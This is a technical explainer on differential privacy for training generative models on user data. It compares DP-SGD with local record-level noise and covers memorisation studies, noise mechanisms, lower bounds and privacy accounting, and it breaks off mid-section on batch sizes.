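# Privatising the data or privatising the training: DP-SGD and local privacy for generative models trained on user data

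## Differential privacy and the two places to add noise

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as text, pictures or patient records. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation, such as a trained model, can depend on any one person's data. To train a generative model on people's messages or photos under such a limit, developers have to add random noise, either during training, on a server that holds the real data, or on each user's device, to every record before it leaves the device. The choice determines whom users have to trust. It also greatly affects how good the model is and how much ordinary training software still works.

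Three kinds of generative model matter here. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, and it writes by repeatedly picking a token using those probabilities. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network called the generator turns random numbers into artificial records. It learns by competing with a second network trained to tell those records from real ones. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image, so it can turn pure noise into a new image.

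### Memorisation and user data

Generative models can store parts of their training data and reproduce them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, say a model has memorised a training sequence when it gives that sequence an unusually high probability, and that the sequence is extracted when a prompt gets the model to write it out. They caution that a capable model can complete a common phrase it has never seen, so a claim of extraction needs a comparison with similar text from outside the training data. Long passages are unlikely to be completed this way. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to reproduce 76.8% and 70.3% of a Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion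 Models*, recovered training images from the image model Stable Diffusion v1.4 by repeatedly adding some noise to an image and denoising it, without captions or access to the training data.

A famous novel or a web shop's stock photo appears many times in data from the internet, while a private message usually does not. But repetition only partly explains what a model memorises. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further) on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The models memorised people's names, even though the names were of no use for the task, which was to write a follow-up plan. In one of these models, the number of times a name occurred in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers could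 extract it. The effect of fine-tuning was less consistent in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters than in smaller ones. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found that stopping training early prevents much of the memorisation but helps least with rare details that are hard to predict from the surrounding text, as phone numbers and patients' diagnoses often are. They also point out that sharing a model's parameters instead of the data does not help, because the parameters contain the memorised values.

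Companies still have good reasons to want user data. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that developers will soon have used most public human-made data, and that hired testers talk to an assistant in a more uniform and guarded way than real users do. OpenAI already trains ChatGPT on conversations from personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts unless users opt out, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out does not remove a Claude user's conversations from the training data of any model that the company has already trained or begun to train.

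OpenAI also takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Deleting names and other identifiers is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. Szep and colleagues observe that rule-based searches cannot reliably find names, because names follow no fixed pattern. The bigger problem is that the remaining details can still identify the writer. If a message mentions a rare illness, a small town and a date, anyone who already knows two of those facts can work out who wrote it. Ponomareva and colleagues describe attacks of this sort, which link supposedly anonymous data with outside sources. Nobody can list in advance what outside information an attacker will have, so a privacy guarantee has to hold whatever the attacker knows.

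### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper, give a definition with this property. Take a randomised procedure M, such as a training run, and two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains one extra unit of data. Such datasets are neighbours. In the form now common in machine learning, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

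Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from M's random choices. Since the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, one unit of data can neither raise nor lower the chance of any output by more than the factor exp(ε), apart from the allowance δ. (The 2006 definition had no δ.) Deleting names does not satisfy the definition, because if a distinctive record goes into the output with only its name removed, that output is certain when the record is in the dataset and impossible when it is not.

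Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a model's training data included a particular person. If we ignore δ, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most exp(ε). For ε = 1, this factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who started at even odds can reach at most 73% certainty, and one who started with a 1-in-1,000 suspicion can reach at most 0.27%. For ε = 10, it is about 22,000, so even odds can become 99.995% and a 1-in-1,000 suspicion can become 96%.

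Practitioners nonetheless accept fairly large values of ε. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) calls an ε below 10 reasonable and one below 1 strong. It reports that ε is typically below 1 for simple database statistics and that deep learning usually relaxes this to 10. On its own, the formal bound at ε = 10 rules out very little. The argument for accepting it is that the bound covers a worst-case attacker, who may hold every other record in the dataset and have vast computing power, while real attackers often see only the released result. This argument is empirical and needs support from tests of the trained model.

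The harm that δ allows depends on the procedure. Dwork and colleagues consider one that publishes each record in full with some small probability. They reject it as a "lottery", because any given person is probably safe but a few people may lose all their privacy in every release. The definition with δ permits this procedure if each record's chance of exposure is at most δ, so the expected number of victims among n units can be as high as δn. Developers therefore set δ well below 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues mention 1/n^1.1 as one choice, which for a million users is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or an expected 0.25 victims in this worst case. The Gaussian noise that is standard in private training fails less badly, because a somewhat looser bound still holds where the ε bound breaks.

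DP does not stop anyone from learning facts about people in general. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that Alice smokes. A differentially private study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. The attacker would have reached that conclusion whether or not Alice took part in the study, so it is not a privacy loss under the definition.

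### What counts as one unit

A value of ε means little until the developer states what one unit of data is. This privacy unit can be a single text or image, or everything one user contributed. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a customer who mentions the same account number to a banking assistant in many conversations. A guarantee that covers each conversation separately can be too weak to stop a model from memorising the number. Even a user-level unit is hard to define for emails and group chats, because one thread holds information about several people.

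A guarantee for single examples implies a much weaker one for users. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that if each user contributes at most 20 examples and training satisfies ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example, the guarantee per user is ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. An ε of 40 is useless as a bound, so a developer who wants to protect users should either design training to give a per-user guarantee from the start or limit each user to fewer examples.

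The guarantee also depends on what "differ in one unit" means. In some definitions, neighbours differ by the addition or removal of a unit, and in others by the replacement of one unit with any other. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so for the same ε the replacement definition gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong. Comparing two published values of ε without checking which definition each uses can mislead by a factor of two.

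### How much noise

The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most that one unit of data can change the quantity the developer wants to release. If the developer counts how many of 10,000 users asked a chatbot about a certain illness, one user can change the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. A sum of arbitrary numbers has no finite sensitivity, because one user could supply a number of any size. The standard remedy is clipping, which bounds the sensitivity by scaling down or cutting off values above a set limit.

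The Laplace mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with exponentially falling sides, whose width is set by a scale:

scale = sensitivity / ε.

For the count with ε = 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.8. If the true count is 300, the published figure will usually be within a few units of it. This satisfies DP with δ = 0 because moving the centre of a Laplace distribution by a distance d changes its density at any point by a factor of at most exp(d/scale). One user moves the centre by at most the sensitivity, so the factor is at most exp(ε).

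The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the normal distribution instead and needs δ > 0. In its classical form, valid for ε below 1, the standard deviation is

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the count would need Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 9.7, more than three times the standard deviation of the Laplace noise. For long lists of numbers, Gaussian noise becomes the smaller of the two, because the mechanisms measure sensitivity differently. Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute changes across the list (the ℓ1 norm), and Gaussian noise on the square root of the sum of their squares (the ℓ2 norm). If one user can change each of 10,000 numbers by 0.01, the ℓ1 sensitivity is 100 and the ℓ2 sensitivity is 1. At the same ε and δ, each number would need Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 283, or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 9.7.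 Private training relies on Gaussian noise because neural networks have millions or billions of parameters.

Two further properties make it possible to build a whole training run from such pieces. The first is composition. When several private procedures use the same data, their ε values add up, as do their δ values. If two hospitals each publish a result with the same ε, a patient who attended both has a guarantee of 2ε. Simple addition gives ε = 10 for a training run of 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01 each. More careful accounting gives smaller totals, and private training depends on it.

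The other is post-processing, which means that further computation on a private output can't weaken its guarantee unless that computation also uses the raw data. If a model's parameters are private, so is every text or image the model generates, whatever the prompt.

### Central and local

In central DP, a trusted party collects the raw data and adds noise to what it releases. In local DP, each device adds noise to its own data before sending anything. A local mechanism A must satisfy, for any two records x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

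Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[A(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

This resembles the central inequality but is much stronger, because local DP has to hide each record on its own, while central DP hides one unit among many. Since x and x′ can be as different as an all-black photo and an all-white one, the sensitivity is the distance between the two most different records that anyone could hold.

In return, local DP protects users from the server. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* explains that central DP protects only the output, so an intruder who breaks into the server finds the real data. With local DP, the intruder finds only noisy records.

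The earlier count shows roughly how much accuracy local privacy loses. Under randomised response, a local technique first used in surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour, each device reports its true yes or no with probability exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 1) and the opposite otherwise. At ε = 0.5, it reports the true answer 62% of the time. The server can correct for the false answers on average, but the corrected count has a standard deviation of about 198, against 2.8 with central Laplace noise. If 300 of the 10,000 users asked about the illness, the central figure is nearly exact and the local one is hard to tell from zero. NIST therefore considers local DP useful only where the signal is very strong. Apple's local system for measuring emoji use, for example, gives useful results only for the most popular emoji.

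For generative models, the main central method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), in which the trainer holds the raw data, clips each example's influence on the model and adds Gaussian noise at every training step. The local alternative is record-level privatisation, in which each device adds noise to its records before sending them to the server for training. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the server can run any training code on those noisy records, any number of times, without further privacy loss. But a model that fits noisy photos well will produce noisy photos. Reshetova, Chen and Özgür (2023), in *Training Generative Models from Privatized Data via Entropic Optimal Transport*, note that earlier work on private GANs had added noise only during training, and they prove that a change to the training objective can, under certain conditions,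 recover the distribution of the original data from noisy records.

The same ε can mean different things in the two settings. If a device sends 50 records, each with local noise at ε = 1, simple addition gives its owner a weaker total guarantee of ε = 50. A central system can guarantee ε = 1 for everything a user contributed, but this does not protect the user from the company holding the data.

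## Deciding whom users must trust and how many users are needed

The choice between local and central noise depends on whom the users need protection from. Local noise protects them from more observers, but it requires more data for the same accuracy. It can require five times as much data for a single yes/no question, and for some learning problems it requires more than any company could collect.

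### Who can see what

*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva et al.) lists the places where an observer could look into a machine-learning system: the raw data, the training set, the updates from single users, partly trained models, the finished parameters and the model's predictions. The table below arranges these by observer. "Yes" means that ε and δ limit what the observer can learn about one unit of data.

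| Observer | What they can see | Does DP-SGD on a central server protect users? | Does record-level privatisation protect users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server that collects the data | Everything that devices send | No, it receives the raw records | Yes, it receives only noisy records |
| The company's staff | Whatever the access rules allow | No, users depend on the access rules | Yes |
| An intruder, or a court with a subpoena | Whatever the company has stored | No, unless the company has already deleted the raw records | Yes |
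| Someone who receives the model | The parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who only queries the model | Generated text or images | Yes | Yes |

The methods have the same entries in the last two rows because of post-processing. The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes that an observer sees the noisy result of every training step, so the guarantee also covers partly trained models.

Record-level privatisation still requires some trust. Users rely on the software on their device to add the noise, and the company that wants the data often writes that software, so someone has to check it.

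Ponomareva and colleagues think companies can often handle the upper rows by limiting access to a few trusted administrators, and that DP matters most for the finished model and its predictions. They also object to local noise in training, because a server that trains on users' updates needs only their sum. They would rather hide individual updates with cryptography or secure hardware than add enough noise to make each one safe to read. This objection is strong for updates but weaker for record-level privatisation, which is meant to give the server a dataset that any training program can read record by record.

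### One yes/no question, one million users

Randomised response, the local method in the earlier count of 10,000 users, also shows where the extra error comes from. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it for surveys in 1965. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which respondents give the correct answer with probability 2/3 and the wrong one with probability 1/3. Anyone who said yes can plausibly claim they did so by chance. A yes is twice as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so exp(ε) = 2 and ε is about 0.69.

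Suppose an attacker sees one report and has to choose between two equally likely values. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, show that under any local mechanism the attacker errs with probability at least 1/(exp(ε) + 1). Randomised response, which reports the true value with probability exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 1), meets this limit exactly. At ε = 1, the device reports the true value 73% of the time and the attacker is wrong 27% of the time.

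Suppose one million users each hold a yes or a no, 300,000 of them hold a yes, and ε = 1. A trusted server counts the yeses and adds Laplace noise once, with scale 1/ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of √2, so the published count is off by about 1.4 people.

With randomised response, the server receives R yeses, of which many are false. On average, R is p times the true count plus (1 − p) times the number of noes, or about 407,600 here. The server solves for the true count:

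estimated count = (R − (1 − p)n) / (2p − 1).

Each report has a variance of p(1 − p) ≈ 0.197, whatever the true answer. The devices randomise independently, so the variances add up to about 197,000 and R has a standard deviation of about 443. Dividing by 2p − 1 ≈ 0.462 increases this to about 960. Local noise therefore shifts the count by roughly 1,000 people, almost 700 times as much as central noise does.

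The standard deviation of the local count is √n · exp(ε/2)/(exp(ε) − 1), which is close to √n/ε when ε is small. As a proportion of all users, the error is about 1/(ε√n) with local noise and 1/(εn) with central noise, ignoring constant factors. Local noise produces a larger error because every device adds its own noise, which only partly cancels out in the total, while a central server adds noise once, however many users there are. To reduce the error to 0.1 percentage points at ε = 1, a central system needs about 1,400 users and a local one about 920,000. Each tenfold gain in accuracy requires ten times as many users centrally and a hundred times as many locally.

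A better local protocol cannot remove this gap. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) proves that any local protocol for such a count has an error at least on the order of √n divided by roughly the number of rounds of communication.

These figures measure error against the million users themselves, but a generative model should learn what the wider population writes or photographs, of which those users are only a sample. If 30% of that population would say yes, the number of yeses in a sample of a million typically varies by about 460 through chance alone. Central noise of 1.4 people is negligible by comparison. Local noise raises the total error from 460 to about 1,060, so at ε = 1 a million noisy answers give an estimate about as accurate as 186,000 true ones would. At ε = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 2,100 true answers. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical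 Minimax Rates* (2013) gives the general rule that, for ε below 1, local privacy reduces the effective sample size from n to at most about ε²n.

A company with many millions of users can therefore estimate the average of one bounded number accurately under local privacy. Numbers without a fixed limit, such as payments, are harder because the device has to clip them before adding noise. A high clipping limit requires more noise, and a low one distorts the average. Duchi and colleagues prove that if the values are only known to have finite variance, the best possible squared error with n users falls as 1/√(nε²) instead of 1/n. With a million users and ε = 1, that is 0.001 instead of 0.000001.

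### Records with many numbers

An image is a long list of numbers, and the device has to protect all of them with one ε. Duchi and colleagues extend randomised response to records of d numbers whose length (ℓ2 norm) is at most r. The device first replaces the record with a point at distance r from zero, in either the record's direction or the opposite one, choosing the probabilities so that the average equals the original record. It then draws a random point on a much larger sphere. With probability p, it draws from the half on the same side as the replacement, and otherwise from the other half.

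The average of many such reports converges to the true average record if the sphere has the right radius, which is proportional to r√d/ε for ε up to 1. The radius has to grow with d because, in high dimensions, almost every point on a hemisphere is nearly perpendicular to the hemisphere's axis, so a single report contains very little information about the record.

A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels. At ε = 1, the radius is about 76r, so every report is about 76 times as long as the longest possible record. The squared error of the average image can be 76², or about 5,800, times what the same number of raw images would give. In that case, a million reports estimate the average about as accurately as 170 raw images.

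This mechanism is close to the best possible. Duchi and colleagues prove that with one round of contact and ε up to 1, the effective sample size for such averages is on the order of nε²/d. Adding Laplace noise to each number separately reduces it by another factor of d. A similar optimal mechanism had about a fifth of the squared error of Laplace noise even in a problem with far fewer numbers, estimating how many people use various drugs. Gaussian noise avoids the extra factor of d here too.

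Privacy noise shrinks faster as the number of users n grows if a trusted server adds it than if each user adds it locally. Up to constants and the δ term, central Gaussian noise adds d/(ε²n²) to the squared error of the average, while sampling error is about 1/n. The privacy noise therefore hardly matters once n is well above d/ε². Local noise adds d/(ε²n), which shrinks only as fast as the sampling error, so a local system always needs about d/ε² times as many users as a system without privacy to reach the same error.

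*Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* (Duchi and Rogers, 2019) shows that a larger ε, a weaker privacy definition or more rounds of communication cannot remove the dependence on the dimension d. It gives an effective sample size of n · min{ε, ε², d}/d, for every ε and any amount of interaction. Between ε = 1 and ε = d, the effective sample size grows in proportion to ε rather than ε², so raising ε from 1 to 10 increases it only tenfold. It reaches n only when ε reaches d, which is too large to guarantee any useful privacy.

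Their proof assumes that the d numbers vary independently, and they note that correlations can make estimation easier. Neighbouring pixels in a photo are strongly correlated, so the bound may be too pessimistic for images. But simple structure does not always help, as Duchi and colleagues show with an average that has only one nonzero entry out of d. This average can be estimated from raw data even when d is exponentially larger than n. With one round of local reports, estimation becomes impossible once d reaches about n, because the devices have no information about which entry is nonzero and must spread their noise over all of them.

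These results concern averages, but they also limit generative models. Anyone with an accurate generator can draw as many samples as they like and compute the average record without using the users' data again. In the worst case, learning the whole distribution is therefore at least as hard as learning its average.

### When devices answer only once

Record-level privatisation also prevents the server from adapting its queries as it learns, because each device sends its noisy records before training begins. In ordinary training, a server with the raw data can query it again at every step to compute which direction to move the current parameters.

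Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show the limits of local privacy by comparing local algorithms with algorithms that use statistical queries. A statistical query asks for the average of a function over all examples, and the answer may be off by a small tolerance. They prove that the two kinds of algorithm can learn the same things with a reasonable amount of data. A single noisy report reveals too little to be useful, so only averages over many reports help.

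Some patterns cannot be detected from such averages. In the parity problem, each example is a string of d bits, and its label depends on whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. A central private algorithm can find these positions with a number of examples proportional to d. A statistical-query algorithm needs more than 2^(d/3) queries unless the answers are accurate to better than 2^(−d/3). For d = 90, it needs about a billion queries or an accuracy of about one in a billion. Under local privacy, the error shrinks at a rate of 1/(ε√n), so reaching that accuracy at ε = 1 would take about 10¹⁸ users.

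To isolate the effect of interaction, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues construct a variant called masked parity. Half of the examples reveal single bits of the secret string that marks the positions included in the parity. The other half carry parity labels, which an additional secret bit may have reversed. With two rounds, the server can recover the string in the first and use it in the second to construct one query that reveals the additional bit. With one round, it must construct that query before recovering the string, and it needs exponentially many examples to get its error much below 25%.

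Masked parity is artificial, but later papers found the same gap in ordinary problems. *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (Daniely and Feldman, 2018) proves it for linear separators, which classify examples by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. That left open the easier and more common case in which the boundary keeps a clear distance, or margin, from every example. *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints* (Dagan and Feldman, 2019) shows that one round can require exponentially many users even with a margin. With a margin of γ, a moderate number of users is enough if there are on the order of 1/γ² rounds, which is about 100 rounds for γ = 0.1. Dagan and Feldman also note that the local systems then in industrial use all worked in one round, because waiting for devices to respond limits the number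 of rounds.

One round is enough for many simpler tasks. Dagan and Feldman list counts, histograms, least-squares regression and principal component analysis (finding the directions in which data varies most), all of which need only simple averages such as means and correlations. Public unlabelled data can also make one-round learning of large-margin classifiers efficient. When they wrote, it was not known whether a few rounds would be enough without such data.

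More recent results extend the gap to other tasks and trust models. *On Computing Pairwise Statistics with Local Differential Privacy* (2024) shows that interaction lowers the achievable error for some statistics computed over pairs of users. *On the Limits of Sparse Linear Model with Shuffled Differential Privacy* (2026) studies fitting a linear model in which only k of d inputs matter, when a trusted intermediary shuffles users' reports before the server sees them. The privacy error grows with √d for one-round protocols and with √k for interactive ones, even when each user contributes many samples. The form of interaction also matters. *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) gives problems, though unusual ones, that need exponentially fewer users if the server can return to the same user than if it can contact each user only once.

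Reshetova and colleagues acknowledge that training from data accessed only once can be exponentially harder. The theorems concern worst cases and mostly classifiers, so they do not show that a generator of faces or messages needs an impossible number of users. They still rule out a one-round method that works efficiently for every kind of data, because a generator that learned examples together with their labels could produce unlimited training data for a classifier and so solve the hard classification problems too. A one-round method can succeed only where the data has a favourable structure or a rough fit is good enough.

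### Noise on the model's outputs

A developer can also train a model without noise, keep it on a server and add noise to what it generates. This protects users only against people who query the model (the last row of the table). Staff, intruders and anyone who obtains the parameters can learn as much about users' data as they could from an ordinary model.

The argument for accepting this is that most users see only the text a model generates. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, point out that DP-SGD has to withstand an attacker who holds the model's weights (its parameters), which customers of a commercial language model do not see. In their view, developers who use DP-SGD for such a service accept its drawbacks to prevent an attack that customers cannot carry out.

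A common way to make predictions private is to split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and add noise to their combined vote. Every answer uses up some of the privacy budget, while a model trained with DP-SGD can answer any number of questions under one guarantee. Generating text uses up the budget faster, because a single paragraph takes hundreds of predictions. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an experimental comparison in which adding noise during training often gave the better trade-off when there were many queries or a lot of training data.

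Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani reduce the privacy loss per token with PAC privacy, a different guarantee that sets the noise according to how much the output varies with the data. They form 128 overlapping subsets of the private text, with every record in exactly 64 of them, and secretly pick one subset at random as the "real" one. For each subset they train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a fixed public model. At each token, the public model supplies candidates and the 128 adapted models vote on them. If they all agree, the vote reveals nothing about which subset is real and needs no noise. If they disagree, the system adds noise scaled to the disagreement to the real subset's vote, then releases the winning token.

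The guarantee is that T tokens reveal at most bT of information about the secret choice, where b is the budget per token. An attacker who starts from even odds when guessing whether the real subset contains a given record can therefore gain at most √(bT/2) in accuracy. With b = 2⁻³², this limits the attacker to 51.08% accuracy after a million tokens. In tests with the language model GPT-2-small on Wikipedia text, the system kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning. At the same limits on the attacker, it kept 98% of the gain available without privacy, while PMixED, an earlier method that adds differential privacy to outputs, kept at most 56%, and only 1% to 3% by a million tokens.

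But a busy service produces far more than a million tokens. By the same formula, the limit on the attacker rises to about 61% after 100 million tokens and 84% after a billion. The researchers estimate that the actual leakage is only about a sixth of the formula's figure, but the proven guarantee still weakens with use.

A more serious problem for private messages is that the model can still reveal memorised text. The researchers made the model memorise a planted test string. At a privacy budget where attackers could not detect whether the real subset contained the string, the system still output it about as often as before. PAC privacy hides which subset is real, but every record is in half of the subsets, so a memorised phone number can still appear in the output. Differential privacy with a small ε and δ limits this because it requires the model to behave much like one that never saw the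 record, which would almost never produce the number.

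## Running DP-SGD step by step

DP-SGD changes ordinary neural-network training by limiting each example's influence and adding random noise. The ordinary method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss (the model's error on them). The gradient has one number per parameter and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. SGD moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, then repeats with a new batch, often many thousands of times.

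DP-SGD makes every training step private and adds up the privacy loss. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) explains why the simpler approach of training normally and adding noise once, to the finished parameters, fails. Nobody has a tight bound on how much one example can change the final parameters of a neural network, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. One example's effect on a single step is much easier to bound.

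### One training step

Before training starts, the developer chooses an expected batch size B, a clipping limit C, a noise multiplier σ, a learning rate η and a number of steps T. If the dataset has n examples, the sampling rate is q = B/n. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Put each example in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss separately for each example i in the batch.
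3. Clip each gradient to length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the ℓ2 norm.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add noise: G = Σ ḡᵢ + z, where every entry of z is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by B and update the parameters: θ_new = θ − η · G/B.

Clipping limits each example's gradient to length C. If C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Adding or removing one example therefore changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, so adding Gaussian noise to the sum is a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. Because the noise is proportional to C, the privacy of a step depends only on σ and q.

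Ordinary training often clips gradients to keep training stable, but usually after averaging them. In DP-SGD, that would not limit each example's influence enough. One example with a very large gradient could determine the direction of the average and change the clipped result by up to 2C, regardless of batch size. If the trainer clips each gradient before averaging, one example can move the average by at most C/B.

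The divisor B is the expected batch size because the actual size depends on which records exist, and that is private. The update uses only the noisy sum, so it counts as post-processing. The developer can therefore replace plain SGD with another optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into updates). McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) use Adam, a popular optimiser, in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) use Muon, a newer one, in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*

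DP-SGD normally uses Gaussian noise because Laplace noise has to be scaled to the ℓ1 norm, which makes it too large for gradients with many entries. In *LAP2*, Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a way to calculate the privacy of Laplace noise under ℓ2 clipping. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to classify sentences by sentiment at ε = 0.54. With their method it reached 87.9% accuracy, slightly above the 87.2% with Gaussian noise and far above the 49.0% with ordinary Laplace noise.

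### What random sampling adds

An example that is not in the batch cannot affect the step. If the attacker doesn't know which examples are in the batch, this uncertainty strengthens the guarantee. A step that is (ε, δ)-DP for the examples in its batch satisfies, for the whole dataset,

ε′ = ln(1 + q(exp(ε) − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

When ε is small, ε′ is close to qε. With q = 0.01, a step with ε = 1 has ε′ ≈ 0.017, almost sixty times smaller, while a step with ε = 5 has ε′ ≈ 0.91, only about five times smaller. Sampling therefore helps most when each step already has a fair amount of noise.

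Over a long run the effect can be very large. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The privacy unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, σ was 0.614 and the expected batch size was 517,989. The 13 trillion training tokens make roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so each step used about one sequence in 25,000. If an attacker knew that a certain sequence was in a batch, that step alone would have an ε of about 11 at the model's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. With secret random batches, all 100,000 steps together have ε ≤ 2 at the same δ.

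The privacy proof therefore depends on how the trainer draws the batches. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024) notes that most accounting methods for DP-SGD assume Poisson sampling, the independent draw in step 1 above. Ordinary training software reads through a shuffled dataset instead, which doesn't meet this assumption.

### Adding up the privacy loss

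The privacy loss of an output o is ln(Pr[o from D] / Pr[o from D′]), where D and D′ are neighbours. It is random because the output is random. The losses from each step add up over a training run, but some are positive and some are negative, so they partly cancel. Adding up the ε values instead gives a worst-case total, as if every step had its largest possible loss. Advanced composition, an older theorem, accounts for this cancellation, and *Connect the Dots* (2022) notes that it often reduces the total for k steps by a factor of about √k.

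Abadi and colleagues obtained much smaller totals with the moments accountant, which uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian. It tracks averages of exp(λ × privacy loss) for many values of λ. Their logarithms add up over the steps, and a tail bound converts the total into ε and δ. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26, advanced composition gives 9.34, and simple addition would give a figure in the hundreds.

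Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, explains that the moments accountant is now part of a more general framework, Rényi DP. It measures the distance between the two output distributions by the Rényi divergence of order α, which gives more weight to large privacy losses as α increases. For a step of DP-SGD with Poisson sampling and a whole number α ≥ 2, this divergence is at most

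R(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σₖ (α choose k) (1 − q)^(α−k) q^k exp((k² − k)/(2σ²)),

where k runs from 0 to α. The accountant multiplies R(α) by the number of steps and converts the result:

ε = T · R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

This holds for every α, so the accountant uses the α that gives the smallest ε. In the example above, α = 20 is about the best choice. The 10,000 steps contribute 0.65 and the conversion contributes 11.5/19 ≈ 0.61, which again gives ε ≈ 1.26.

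A simpler version works if every step uses the whole dataset. The divergence is then α/(2σ²), which is proportional to α, so one number describes it. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) builds zero-concentrated DP (zCDP) on this idea. A procedure is ρ-zCDP if its divergence is at most ρα for every α > 1. Each full-batch step has ρ = 1/(2σ²), the values of ρ add up, and the total converts to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). For example, 1,000 steps with σ = 100 have a total ρ of 0.05, which gives ε ≈ 1.57 at δ = 10⁻⁵. But zCDP needs a bound at every order, and random sampling stops helping at high orders, so zCDP is better suited to methods without random sampling, such as DP-FTRL, which makes the noise in different steps partly cancel.

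The most exact accountants keep the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss instead of a few averages. *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains that the distribution for two steps combined is the convolution of their separate distributions. A computer can calculate convolutions quickly with Fourier transforms. The software has to divide the distribution into small intervals and round so that it never understates the loss. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) reduced the computing time for k identical steps from at least about k^1.5 to about √k.

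Ponomareva and colleagues compare the accounting methods for a dataset of one million examples, with batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. After one epoch (enough steps to process as many examples as the dataset contains), Rényi accounting gives ε = 1.2 and the privacy loss distribution gives 0.59. After 100 epochs, they give 4.95 and 4.62. Using the privacy loss distribution therefore roughly halves ε after one epoch but lowers it by only about 7% after 100.

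These accountants, often called lossless, do not always give the smallest ε. Bok studies fixed-size batches, where neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one example. In this setting, a lossless accountant needs one pair of worst-case distributions that covers every value of ε. A Rényi accountant can use a different pair for each order α, which gives a stronger guarantee for some parameters. Both accountants give valid upper bounds on ε, so a developer can compute both and report the smaller.

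### Why the batches have to be so large

The noise vector z has one entry for each of the model's d parameters. The squares of the entries add up, so its length is close to σC√d. After division by the batch size,

noise length ≈ σC√d / B.

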